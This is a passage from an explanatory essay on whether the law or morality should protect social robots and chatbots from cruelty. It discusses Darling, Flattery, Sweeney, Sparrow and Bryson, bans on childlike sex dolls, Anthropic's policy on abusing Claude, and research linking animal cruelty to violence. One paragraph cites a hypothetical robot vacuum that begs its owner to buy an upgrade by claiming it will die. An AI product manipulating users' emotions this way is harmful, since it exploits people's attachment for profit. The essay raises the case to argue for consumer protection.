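- The state would have to pay to establish and enforce the law.
- The law would restrict what people may do with their own property.
- It could distort the market in either direction. Protection might make social robots more valuable and so speed up their spread, or it might change prices in a way that reduced production and useful research.
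- Companies could exploit people's emotional bonds with robots. Darling notes that lawmakers have to deal with this danger whether or not they protect robots, but that a law which increased sales could make it more pressing.
- Some critics think that social robots encourage people to stop distinguishing between what is real and what is fake, which could undermine values worth keeping.

Darling concludes that the question of whether to protect social robots is "by no means simple" and that it is time to begin thinking about it. She does not draft a statute or recommend a penalty.

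### Darling's view in 2021

By the time Darling published *The New Breed* in 2021, she was more doubtful about the Kantian reason. Selinger (2021), in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, asked her whether abusing robots leads people to abuse one another. He pointed out that most players of violent video games seem able to keep the norms of a game separate from those of everyday life, though a robot, unlike a character in a game, is in the same room as the person who hits it. Darling thanked him for recognising that her views might have changed. She called his question empirical and said "we just don't have the empirical answers yet".

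She now told the history of animal protection with more suspicion. In her account, campaigners in the 1800s realised that sympathy for animals would not be enough to persuade society to protect them by law, so they argued that people who were allowed to be cruel to animals would be cruel to people too. She said that they had no evidence for this. The argument caught on because of class prejudice, since its supporters claimed that the lower classes beat their animals and were a danger to everyone else. This history suggests that the argument's popularity is no evidence for it, though the argument could still be right.

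Darling still expected laws against violence towards some lifelike robots, because the violence would make people uncomfortable, much as people protect some animals while eating others. When Selinger asked whether this meant that robots would be protected for arbitrary reasons, such as looking cute, Darling agreed but added that she was not calling it the best path. She had kept her 2012 prediction about attachment, but now treated it as an open question whether cruelty to robots makes people inhumane. This is a change of emphasis from the original paper, which was tentative, but a clear retreat from the confident "yes" that she gave at the Berkman Center.

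The book also uses the comparison with animals to discuss responsibility for accidents. Darling thinks blaming a runaway robot for the harm it does would be as absurd as blaming a tiger that escaped because a zookeeper was careless. She also applies the comparison to the worry that people who love robots will neglect one another. Some psychologists once feared that people too attached to their dogs would lose the capacity for warm human relationships, and she says they were obviously wrong.

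In the interview, Darling was more worried about what companies might do to people through robots. Selinger described Woody Hartzog's scenario in which a family's charming robot vacuum cleaner coughs and begs "Daddy" to buy a software upgrade, saying it will die without one. Darling called this concern urgent and wanted consumer protection law to address it before designers learn to make more compelling robots. Like her proposal to protect robots, such a law would respond to people's attachment to them, but it would restrict manufacturers rather than people who kick robots. The case for it also would not depend on whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people.

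### Bans on childlike sex dolls and robots

No well-known law makes cruelty to robots an offence in itself. The closest laws concern sex dolls and robots that resemble children. In 2019 Australia made it a crime to possess a childlike sex doll, in terms broad enough to cover other objects used in the same way. Germany banned making, selling, buying and possessing such dolls in 2021. In 2018 the United States House of Representatives passed a bill against importing and transporting childlike sex dolls and robots, but the Senate did not vote on it.

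Supporters of these measures have relied heavily on predicted effects. The German government argued that using such a doll could lower a person's inhibitions about abusing a real child. The American bill included findings that the dolls and robots lead to rape and make sex between adults and minors seem normal. These are brutalization arguments, and the duty they imply is owed to children. Like Darling's proposal, the bans limit what owners may do in private with their own property, but they do not protect the object. Police can destroy a seized doll without defeating the purpose of the ban, but destroying robots would be a strange way to enforce a law against cruelty to them.

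In *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots*, Gordon and Nyholm summarise two different grounds on which philosophers have defended restrictions. John Danaher argues that society should not allow sex with childlike robots because it would damage the user's moral character and because the act itself shows moral insensitivity. Both reasons concern character. Litska Strikwerda, whose main concern is computer-generated child pornography, argues that it harms moral character and undermines respect for persons, and she extends both objections to childlike robots.

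Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri disagree. They think that sex with children is wrong because it harms them or risks doing so, but that a person who cannot help being attracted to children does nothing wrong just by having the desire. They argue that using a robot to avoid harming a child is permissible and can even show respect and concern for real children. Gordon and Nyholm reply that the robot could instead act like a gateway drug and encourage the person to abuse a child later.

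Moen and Sterri are right that a substitute which prevented abuse would weaken the case for a ban based on effects. Nobody can find out whether the robots would prevent abuse just by thinking about them. In another paper, Danaher recommends restrictive regulation partly because it is unclear whether such robots would do any good, for example in therapy. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty when a mistake could mean that more children are abused, but a ban could also lead to more abuse if the robots would in fact have reduced it.

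Danaher's claim about moral insensitivity does not depend on these effects. If a man uses a doll because it looks like a child, it is natural to say that he is expressing an attitude to children. The connection is much weaker when a teenager blows up a Furby. Someone could also agree that using the doll expresses a terrible attitude but deny that the state should punish people for attitudes that harm no one. Gordon and Nyholm conclude that a Kantian approach gives no strong argument either for or against allowing the robots. A robot is not a rational being, so nobody can violate a direct duty to it, and they think the objection from brutalization needs empirical support. They note that Kant himself would almost certainly have condemned the robots' use, since he thought all sex outside heterosexual marriage immoral, but few modern Kantians would accept that reason.

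### Anthropic's rules on abusing Claude

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in "rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive user interactions", such as requests for sexual content involving minors. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* describes the feature as part of the company's study of model welfare, which concerns whether an AI system has interests that matter for its own sake. Anthropic was therefore acting in case people have direct duties to the models, whereas Darling assumed that the robots she discussed felt nothing.

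In October 2026 Anthropic went further and prohibited the abuse itself, in a rule that took effect on 12 November. Its *Usage Policy* forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in a list that also covers harassing people and glorifying cruelty to animals. The animal rule applies to content that promotes cruelty, since users cannot hurt an animal by typing, whereas the rule about Claude applies to how users themselves treat the model.

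Anthropic was less explicit about its reason this time. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abusive behaviour towards its models among the matters the new policy addresses, but The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) reported that the policy does not explicitly cite model welfare. The rule also does not mention the user's character or any risk to other people. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the addition "aligns with a step we've already taken", which was to let Claude end conversations, as it can now also do in the programming tool Claude Code. This link to the earlier measure makes concern for the model the more likely reason, but the wording is also compatible with Darling's reasons.

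According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban applies only when users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and it leaves room for ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and testing and research. These exceptions resemble Carruthers' distinction between hurting animals for fun and hurting them as part of a job. But someone who thinks animals have moral standing may also allow painful research when its benefits are great enough, so an exception for research is also consistent with a direct duty.

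The means of enforcement fit the welfare explanation somewhat better. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the main sanction is ending the conversation and that Anthropic did not explicitly mention banning users for this behaviour, although the policy's general terms allow it to suspend or terminate access for any violation. If Claude can suffer, ending the conversation stops the abuse at once. It does much less to reform the user, who has already been cruel and may learn only that the chat will close.

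## Whether the argument carries over from animals to robots

Darling thought that Kant's argument about animals extended logically to robotic companions, but she did not set out the steps. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, does so and defends the argument against its critics. His version concerns sentient-like robots, which look and behave as if they could feel, whether or not they can:

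1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

The first premise is a claim about psychology. Flattery finds it plausible but knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. He assumes the second premise, which is a moral claim. If both are true, the conclusion holds even if no robot ever feels anything, because people owe the duty to one another.

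Flattery defines treating a robot "badly" as treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral standing. This definition is broader than the argument needs. It includes making a robot work all night without pay, but a robot that never complains arouses no pity for its owner to suppress, so it is hard to see how this would harden him. The first premise is most plausible when the robot cries out or struggles. It also concerns only regular mistreatment, so the argument gives little reason to condemn a man who smashes a robot once, unless he is likely to make a habit of it.

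The second premise is too broad to justify a law by itself. Having several drinks or working in a stressful job such as policing may also make people more likely to treat others badly, but few would ban either. Flattery accepts that it is difficult to decide how much of morality to turn into law. The answer presumably depends on the size of the risk and on what people would lose by avoiding it. Society needs police officers, but nobody needs to torture a robot dinosaur, so even a fairly small effect might be a reason to discourage such torture. Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, would require people to treat robots respectfully if there were "any chance" that doing otherwise would affect how they treat one another. That standard would also rule out having several drinks or working as a police officer.

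### Animals suffer and robots do not

An obvious objection to comparing robots with animals is that animals suffer and robots do not. David Levy raises it even though he supports rights for robots. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, also think the comparison is misleading, mainly because robots cannot suffer.

This would be a good answer to someone who claimed that a robot dog deserves protection for the same reason as a real one. But in Kant's argument, a dog's suffering matters only because of the sympathy it arouses in people. If a robot's whimper arouses the same sympathy, the argument applies to the robot too. Levy's reason for protecting robots doesn't require them to suffer either. He fears that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may conclude that people can acceptably be treated the same way.

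The objection does show that the overall case for protecting animals is stronger than the case for protecting robots. If the first premise is false, anyone who thinks that robots feel nothing cannot appeal to a direct duty to them instead.

### What people believe about robots

Sweeney (2022) objects in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* that we believe a yelping dog is in pain and a yelping robot is not. A man who gets used to kicking robots may therefore not be getting used to hurting anything, and his habit may not affect how he treats beings that he thinks can feel. This objection is stronger than Levy's because it disputes the first premise, which is about human psychology. A Kantian can easily accept that robots don't suffer, but has to explain why knowing this doesn't protect people's sympathy for one another.

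Sweeney agrees that people pity robots. In a theory she calls fictional dualism, she compares this pity to our feelings about fiction. On her view, a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character that people create for it in response to how it looks and moves. Someone who feels sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa is imagining a character who wants to get out. An audience that cries at a film may be laughing about it minutes later, and she expects distress at seeing a robot damaged to fade in the same way.

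Flattery replies, much as a defender of Kant can reply to Nozick, that our moral reactions depend more on how something behaves than on what we believe about it. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicks Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it keeps its balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although they presumably knew that Spot could not feel the kick. Flattery thinks that mistreating such a robot triggers the reactions that normally stop us from hurting people, and that if we keep suppressing these reactions, we weaken them. We need them to behave well because we can't stop to deliberate every time we deal with another person.

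The response to Spot is evidence that robots can trigger moral reactions, and Sweeney largely accepts that they can. But the first premise requires that suppressing these reactions weakens them, and that a person who becomes indifferent to robots becomes indifferent to people. The response to Spot is not evidence for either claim.

Sweeney's comparison with the cinema is not decisive either. Someone who cries at a film is exercising sympathy, whereas someone who keeps kicking a whimpering robot may have to override it. An actor who plays a torturer every night for a year is a closer comparison, though it is not obvious that the part would make him less kind. Some people may also have no pity to override. Sweeney observes that young children playing a skateboarding game often find it hilarious to fling the skateboarder at a wall. Flattery's explanation does not apply to a teenager who kicks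 a robot in the same spirit, and applies best to people who pity the robot but kick it anyway.

Experiments could help resolve this disagreement. Researchers could tell some participants that a robot might feel pain and others that it cannot, have them all mistreat it, and then observe how they treat other people. The results would support Sweeney if only those who thought the robot might feel pain became less kind, and Flattery if both groups became less kind to the same degree.

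Sweeney also asks whether people could use robots to practise violence. She concedes that kicking a robot is physically closer to kicking a person than pressing a button in a video game is. But she imagines a student who has learned self-defence by fighting a robot and then faces a person for the first time, with warm skin, sweat and perhaps blood. She thinks fighting the person would feel entirely different, and that hurting someone would still be emotionally difficult even if robots became physically indistinguishable from people. In her view, we have more to fear from a person who thoughtlessly kills an insect than from one who needlessly damages a robot.

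Sweeney suggests that attacking robots might be a safe way to let out aggression. She offers no evidence for this, just as Flattery has none for a causal link between attacking robots and harm. They differ partly over what to do until there is evidence. Sweeney opposes restricting people's freedom without good evidence of harm, and the lack of it is a good reason not to send anyone to prison for smashing a robot. But a parent deciding whether to let a child beat a robot dog needs much less evidence, and Sweeney agrees that parents may discourage behaviour that the law should allow. Her example is teaching a child to destroy all their teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies, which is legal but not good parenting.

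### Whether the robot has to represent a person

Another objection concerns sex robots. In *Robots, rape, and representation*, Sparrow (2017) argues that it would be unethical to design realistic female robots that refuse sex so that users can act out rape. He thinks that acting out rape with a robot represents the rape of a woman, expresses disrespect for women and shows a serious defect of character, and that it may increase the rate of real rape.

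Sparrow partly supports the argument for protecting robots. But he also claims that abusing a robot can encourage abuse of women only if the act represents such abuse, and Flattery sees a possible objection to the argument in this claim. If the same is true of mistreatment in general, a man could avoid any bad effect by thinking of the robot as a machine while he smashes it.

Flattery replies that people dealing with a sentient-like robot either unconsciously represent a living being or don't. If they do, the man can't avoid it just by deciding to think of the robot as a machine. If they don't, then people have moral reactions to robots without representing a living being, so Flattery concludes that representation is unnecessary.

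The first half of this reply seems right, although it depends on how the mind works. The second half has the same gap as his answer to Sweeney. Even if people react to a robot without representing a person, their reactions may not affect how they later treat people.

Whom a robot represents may also affect who is at risk of mistreatment. In a later paper, *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. If this made him treat anyone worse, we would expect it to be black people in particular. An experiment that measured only his kindness to people in general might miss the effect.

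### Rights for our own sake

Some philosophers object that the rights this argument supports are not real rights. Mark Coeckelbergh thinks the reason for giving something moral consideration should lie at least partly in its own well-being or status. John-Stewart Gordon calls it a "great weakness" that the argument gives the robot itself no moral claim. David Gunkel criticises Darling's proposal for centring on human beings and treating others as instruments.

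Flattery answers that these critics ignore the argument's assumptions. If robots can't be sentient and only sentient beings have moral standing, a robot is not an "other" whom anyone could wrong by using it as an instrument.

This answer is convincing, partly because a robot that feels nothing has no suffering for the argument to leave out. Schopenhauer's similar complaint about Kant had force because a beaten horse does suffer. The critics are right that people would owe the robot nothing, but a defender could call the rules "protections" instead of "rights" without changing what they require.

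Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also disagree with Flattery more deeply, because they think moral standing comes from how people relate to a being rather than from properties such as sentience, which are hard to define and detect. On this view, a robot that people treat as a companion might have standing after all. But it is hard to accept that a lonely person or a stray dog would matter less because nobody has a relationship with them. Coeckelbergh believes we should always treat human beings well because they are human, and he presents arguments from relationships as extra protection in case people stop believing this.

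In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, Mamak (2022) avoids the question of standing by proposing to ban only public violence against robots. He compares this with Polish rules against indecency, swearing and drinking in public. People may do these things at home, but the law protects others from having to witness them. His proposal requires only that many people find violence against robots disturbing, not that it makes anyone crueller. Sweeney replies that by this reasoning we would have to ban boxing, which children may watch on television. Mamak could answer that people choose to watch boxing, whereas someone walking down the street can't choose whether to see a man beat a robot.

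### Cruelty to something that feels nothing

The character argument does not require the first premise. Sparrow thinks cruelty to a robot can be a real vice even if it has no effect on how a person later treats people or animals. He imagines a man who owns a very lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries out. The man beats it with growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. In another example, someone builds a robot that looks like a former partner and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects most people to think this is wrong even if the former partner never finds out. The former partner would be upset to find out, but Sparrow points out that this distress would be puzzling unless they already thought the act was wrong. Feinberg said something similar about people distressed by cruelty to animals.

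Sparrow explains these judgements with virtue ethics, which evaluates acts by asking what kind of person would do them. Virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic feelings and fantasies, so a person can show cruelty without hurting anything. He thinks only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot. He prefers this argument to one about effects because people have argued for decades about whether violent or sexist media change behaviour, and neither side is likely to persuade the other.

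But can an act show cruelty if the agent believes that nothing feels it? Sparrow compares abusing a robot to a bungled attempt at murder, which we condemn almost as strongly as murder even if it had no chance of success. The comparison is imperfect, because a would-be murderer is trying to kill someone, whereas a man who knows that his robot dog feels nothing is not trying to cause pain. He is more like someone who doesn't believe in magic but enjoys sticking pins into a doll of his neighbour. If this is cruel, it is because he enjoys the thought of his neighbour's pain.

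Whether abusing a robot shows cruelty therefore depends on what the person enjoys. A man who imagines the robot dog's agony and enjoys it seems cruel. An engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance does not, and a teenager who blows up a Furby may just like explosions. Because the same act could show cruelty in one person and not in another, the argument is a poor basis for a law against particular acts.

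As with animals, the character argument makes a psychological assumption. The claim that only a cruel person would enjoy torturing a robot assumes that enjoying pretend suffering goes with a lack of concern for real suffering. If many people who enjoyed it were as compassionate as anyone else, we would have little reason to call them cruel. If Carruthers' astronaut Astrid threw her darts at a robot cat that screamed, the robot would feel no more than the Mona Lisa does, so what the act revealed about her would depend on why she enjoyed the scream.

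*Sympathy for Dolores* (Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, 2019) argues that mistreating social robots cultivates vices and so damages the character of the person who does it. This claim is stronger than Sparrow's because it requires the abuse to change the person.

Sparrow does not think kindness to robots is a virtue. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, gives it treats and takes it for walks, and sees nothing to admire in this. Following Aristotle, he holds that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness. A cruel person doesn't need to be wise, so misunderstanding robots in this way doesn't rule out vice.

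Sparrow makes some exceptions. A person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs. A person who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may also be showing real kindness. This could apply to a nursing home resident with dementia who strokes a robotic seal.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry, arguing that vice takes practical knowledge too, since a person who wants to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. Sparrow could reply that this is only skill, and that practical wisdom also includes knowing what is worth doing. But if patting a robot dog is not kindness because the robot can't enjoy it, one might equally say that beating it is not cruelty because it can't suffer. To answer this, Sparrow has to rely on his claim that vices, unlike virtues, don't need a suitable target.

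Coeckelbergh also has a more general argument for giving robots what he calls indirect moral standing. He imagines "Teddy Bear 2.0", an intelligent robot version of the toy. A child with an ordinary teddy bear has to imagine the bear's side of the relationship, but the robot helps to create the illusion that someone is there. Coeckelbergh thinks this gives us more reason to protect the robot than the ordinary bear, for instance because others may see a person who abuses it as vicious, or because its owner has grown attached to it. He would answer Sellars' question about stuffed animals by saying that robots differ from them in degree.

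This seems right about attachment, since destroying a toy in front of a child is worse the more strongly the child feels about it. It is less convincing about vice, because the public may judge people unfairly. Even if most people came to think that only a monster would switch off a talking teddy bear, their opinion would not make a father who switched one off at bedtime a bad person.

### Making robots seem less alive

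Suppose the first premise is true and abusing sentient-like robots does make people crueller. Society could respond by passing a law to protect the robots, but it could also build fewer of them. According to Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that society could restrict the design of humanoid robots instead of what people do to them, for instance by making sure robots show no signs of suffering.

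Flattery argues that supporters of the argument should prefer this solution because they aim to protect people, and avoiding the risk does this more effectively than creating it and then trying to control it by law. Laws giving rights to robots would also be new and controversial. He therefore proposes that designers should minimize the appearance of sentience, other things being equal.

Margaret Boden and colleagues had already proposed that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that their machine nature should be transparent. A robot with a see-through panel over its circuits might satisfy that rule, but it would not satisfy Flattery's principle if it still whimpered. Flattery assumes that people react to a whimper even when they know it comes from a machine. His principle concerns features that provoke an involuntary response. He doesn't ask designers to prevent every attachment,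 which would be impossible, since people have treated vacuum cleaners and even rocks as pets.

Flattery allows exceptions where lifelike features do enough good, such as in health care. These exceptions could cover many of the robots Darling wrote about, since a robotic seal comforts people largely because it seems alive. But the principle could still rule out features that serve no such purpose. For example, a robotic seal can respond to stroking without screaming when someone hits it, and a vacuum cleaner can clean floors without begging for its life.

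Removing the signs of pain might not prevent all the effects that worry Levy and Darling. A child who watches an adult punch a silent humanoid robot may still learn to punch. Hiding the signs of suffering in animals would not be a solution, because they would suffer just as much, whereas making robots silent wrongs nobody if they feel nothing.

### Bryson's concern about people

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion about design for a different reason. She worries that people will care too much about robots, not that abusing robots will make people cruel. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that treating robots as persons harms real people. By "slaves" she means owned servants that are not people. She thinks it would be wrong to let anyone believe that their robot is a person.

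Bryson mainly argues that people have limited time and attention for relationships. If a man spends his evenings with a robot, he may neglect his family or friends, and he may prefer the robot because it never argues and he can switch it off when he is bored. She also fears that institutions will blame machines for decisions their owners and makers should answer for. As an early sign of this, she describes an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport.

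These are empirical claims too, and Bryson accepts that the effects could go either way. Isolated elderly people are healthier with companions such as dogs, and she allows that a strong attachment to a robot might sometimes be good for a person and for society. Her argument is strongest when a robot replaces human company someone could otherwise have had. It does not show that people should be free to abuse robots, since a man can stop beating his robot dog without spending any more time with it. A law to protect robots would cost some public money, but Bryson worries more that it might encourage people to think of robots as persons.

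She puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers, who she says must build robots to which their owners owe nothing. She says they should mass-produce the bodies and keep copies of each robot's memory elsewhere, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. They should also avoid human-like shapes where possible. A Kantian might worry that a child who grows up giving orders to a human-like slave will become domineering, but this worry is much weaker if the robot looks like a household appliance.

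Bryson writes that we have obligations "regarding robots, but not really to them". Kant said much the same about animals, but he concluded that we should be kind to them, whereas Bryson concludes that we should spend no more on robots than their usefulness justifies. The two conclusions are compatible. Someone could think that people should not torture lifelike robots or devote their lives to them, and that both problems would be smaller if fewer robots seemed alive.

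### Chatbots and systems that might be sentient

Bryson counts any digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot, even if it has no body that someone could physically abuse. Her argument applies easily to chatbots, since people can spend as much time talking to a program as to a machine with a face.

It is less clear that Flattery's argument applies to chatbots. He thinks cruelty to animals is a better guide to the effects of robot abuse than violent video games are, because robots and animals both have bodies. This gives him a reason to expect weaker effects from abusing a chatbot, but verbal abuse doesn't require a body. When Sweeney argues that attacking a robot is poor preparation for attacking a person, she relies partly on how different the two feel physically. Typing an insult to a chatbot physically feels the same as typing it to a colleague, so that part of her argument fails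 for chatbots. She can still say that people know the chatbot has no feelings to hurt. Any spillover from chatbots is more likely to be rudeness or bullying than physical violence.

Sparrow's character argument needs little change to apply to chatbots, because a person can enjoy fantasies of cruelty in writing. A user who spends hours making a chatbot plead for mercy may reveal as much about himself as a man who beats a robot dog. But a novelist might ask for the same words to write a scene, so motive matters here too.

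These arguments change if some AI systems might be sentient. Sweeney limits her objection to present circumstances, in which people generally don't believe that robots feel pain, and says that the case for robot rights would need to be reassessed if they came to believe it. Her reason for expecting no spillover would disappear even if that belief were false, because a man who kicked a robot he thought was in pain would be getting used to causing what he took to be suffering.

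If a system were sentient, hurting it would wrong the system itself, on the common view that sentience is enough for moral standing. Kant would disagree, as he did about dogs. Danaher criticises Johnson and Verdicchio for simply asserting that robots cannot suffer. He argues that sentience is private, so behaviour is the best evidence for it, and that we should treat anything that consistently behaves as if it were sentient as having moral standing.

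This test is hard to apply to chatbots, because developers train them on human writing and can also train them to claim or deny that they have feelings. A chatbot that says it is in pain may be repeating a pattern in its training data. Its denials are also poor evidence, so the test may leave us unsure.

Uncertainty about whether a robot can suffer strengthens the character argument. A man who torments a robot that he thinks might suffer can't excuse himself by saying he knew it couldn't. He is like a hunter who fires into a bush without checking whether someone is behind it. Coeckelbergh similarly recommends giving some protection to robots whose moral standing is in doubt, because people have made serious mistakes about the standing of animals and other human beings.

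Flattery's advice that designers remove the signs of feeling from robots is riskier if the robots might be sentient. He assumes they are not, in which case removing the signs does not harm them. But training a possibly sentient system never to express distress could hide suffering without preventing it. Bryson's rule that manufacturers should build only machines to which people owe nothing would avoid this problem, but only if manufacturers could tell which machines those are.

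## Evidence from animal cruelty and violent video games

Researchers cannot run the most direct test of Kant's claim about cruelty, which would assign some people at random to torment animals for years and then compare how they and everyone else treated other people. They have instead compared criminal records, questioned violent people about their past, and tracked crime in places with slaughterhouses. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about robots also cite research on violent video games, which includes experiments because shooting a character on a screen does not hurt anyone.

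Research on animal abuse and research on slaughterhouses test different claims. Studies of animal abuse usually count only deliberate cruelty. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* (Gullone, 2011) defines abuse as behaviour intended to harm an animal, by someone who understands that the animal is motivated to avoid the harm. This excludes veterinary procedures and ordinary farming, even when the animals suffer. These studies are therefore about people like Carruthers' astronaut Astrid, who throws darts at her cat because she is bored, while slaughterhouse studies are about people more like his farm-hands, who hurt animals to earn a living.

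### Criminal records

Many people believe that violent criminals start with animals and move on to people, as Tom Nero does in Hogarth's prints. Criminologists call this the violence graduation hypothesis. It implies that cruelty to animals comes before violence to people and leads to violence in particular, not just to crime in general.

In 1999, Arnold Arluke and colleagues tested both implications by comparing the criminal records of 153 people who had an official record of animal abuse with those of 153 neighbours who had none. The abusers were more likely to have been violent towards people, but also to have committed property, drug and public disorder offences. In a 1997 report for a Massachusetts animal protection society, Arluke and two colleagues had found that animal abusers were about five times as likely as others to commit violent crimes, four times as likely to commit property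 crimes, and three times as likely to have a record for drugs or disorderly conduct. In the 1999 study, animal abuse was no more likely to come before a violent offence than after it.

The finding about dates is weaker than it looks, because a criminal record shows when the authorities caught someone, not when he started. A boy who tormented cats at eight and hit his girlfriend at twenty would probably have a record only for the assault. Kant and Hogarth both thought this progression began in childhood, when official records are least informative.

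The finding about other crimes is more damaging to the graduation hypothesis than to Kant's view. Kant said that a cruel man becomes hard in his dealings with people, and a hard man might steal from them as well as hit them. But it is less clear how dulled sympathy would lead to drug offences, so something else about these people probably explains at least part of their records.

Other researchers have reported that cruelty comes first. *Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty* contrasts Arluke's result with six such studies, published between 2000 and 2004. Several of them asked prisoners about their childhoods, which almost guarantees that finding. If a man is in prison for an assault he committed at thirty, any cruelty he remembers from childhood must have come earlier. It doesn't follow that the cruelty contributed to the assault, and he may also have been hitting other children at the time.

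Studies that begin with the worst offenders also cannot show how many children who abuse animals become murderers. In one group of 36 convicted sexual murderers, many of them serial killers, more than half had abused animals as children or adolescents. But murderers of this kind are so rare that the proportion of animal-abusing children who become one must be tiny. According to Faunalytics' *Animal Abuse As A Sentinel For Human Violence*, a summary of a critical article, most violent offenders report no animal abuse.

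### Surveys and studies over time

Surveys avoid the gaps in official records by asking people directly. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* cites surveys in which 41 per cent of men arrested for domestic violence said they had been cruel to animals as adults, compared with 1.5 per cent of the general population. Among women whose partners had abused them, 53 per cent reported cruelty to their pets, compared with 13 per cent of other women. This is much better evidence than the charity officer's remark on which Carruthers relied, and it leaves little doubt that animal cruelty and domestic violence are associated.

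But some of this cruelty is itself a way of hurting a person. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* reports that 50 to 75 per cent of women in violent relationships say their partner has harmed or threatened a pet, often to frighten or control them. A man who strangles his wife's dog to punish her for going out is already being cruel to her. Such cases produce a strong correlation between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people without the first causing the second.

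A meta-analysis published in 2013 pooled earlier studies to test whether the link is specific to violence. In 14 studies of prisoners and patients, those who were violent were more likely than those who were not to have a history of cruelty to animals. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and the studies did not adjust for those differences. A second analysis, of five different studies, found that among men and in mixed-sex groups, animal cruelty was correlated as closely with non-violent offending as with violent offending, and the association with violence was modest.

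Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people for years, are the best available evidence on whether cruelty to animals comes before violence, because they don't rely on prisoners' memories. In several studies of this kind, or close to it, children who were cruel to animals were more likely to be violent later. In several of them, though, cruelty predicted non-violent crime equally well. Even if the cruelty came first, it may not have caused the violence, since something else may have caused both.

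Organisations that campaign against animal cruelty have begun to describe the link more cautiously. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) says that, despite popular belief, people do not always begin with animals and "graduate" to humans. It describes animal cruelty as one of several kinds of antisocial behaviour that a person may engage in at the same time or over a lifetime. The concession is notable because a campaigning group has an obvious interest in the stronger claim.

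### How a shared trait could produce the correlation

Suppose that 100 men out of 1,000 have very little empathy. Of these, 30 per cent abuse animals and 30 per cent hit people, but neither habit makes the other more likely. Among the other 900, only 2 per cent abuse animals and 2 per cent hit people, again independently. There would then be 48 animal abusers, about 9 of whom (19 per cent) also hit people. Of the 952 men who don't abuse animals, about 39 (4 per cent) would hit people. Animal abusers would be nearly five times as likely to be violent, even though abusing animals has no effect in this example on whether a man hits people.

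The figures are invented, but they show that abusers can differ greatly from others even if the cruelty causes none of the difference. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to measure empathy before the cruelty began and compare children who had the same amount of it. They would have to do the same for every other trait or experience that might matter, including impulsiveness and drinking.

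Violence in the family is one such experience. Gullone describes research by Stephen Kellert and Alan Felthous, who interviewed criminals and non-criminals about their childhoods. Three quarters of the aggressive criminals said they had been repeatedly and excessively abused as children, compared with 31 per cent of the non-aggressive criminals and 10 per cent of the non-criminals. A later study of boys with behavioural problems found that those who abused animals were twice as likely as the others to have suffered abuse or seen domestic violence. A boy whose father beats him may learn that the strong are allowed to hurt the weak, and go on to hurt animals and later his wife.

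Gullone concludes that animal abuse is one form of antisocial behaviour among others, and that it would be surprising if it did not occur alongside violence to people. In an analysis of children's conduct problems, the median age at the first incident was six for fighting, six and a half for animal abuse, seven for bullying and seven and a half for assault. Children who do these things apparently start them at about the same age, with fighting first if anything. Psychiatrists also count cruelty to animals among the criteria for conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently violate rules and other people's rights, so any correlation between such cruelty and the disorder is partly a matter of definition.

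Flattery accepts that an underlying trait probably explains some cases but doubts that it explains them all. He adds that abusing animals may strengthen the trait. A callous man who beats his dog every day might become more callous than he would have been otherwise. None of the research described so far rules this out. But Kant's argument needs it to be true, so using the correlation as evidence for it would beg the question. Sweeney notes that punishing a man for harming an animal might well deter him from harming a person, but that punishing him for harming a person might equally protect animals.

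This evidence fits the character argument better than the brutalization argument. If cruelty to animals and violence to people often come from the same lack of empathy, then Kant was right that we can judge a man's heart by his treatment of animals, at least as a rough guide. Carruthers can also say that Astrid's darts are evidence of her character. Neither claim requires that such acts make a person worse.

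Some evidence also supports Carruthers' view that the connection depends on culture. Felthous and Kellert argued that violence to people is more closely associated with repeated, serious cruelty to animals that society values, such as dogs, than with cruelty to animals such as rats. Carruthers would expect this in a society that treats pets as honorary humans. But a simpler explanation is that torturing a dog breaks a stronger social rule than killing a rat, so it takes a more antisocial person to do it.

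### Slaughterhouses and crime

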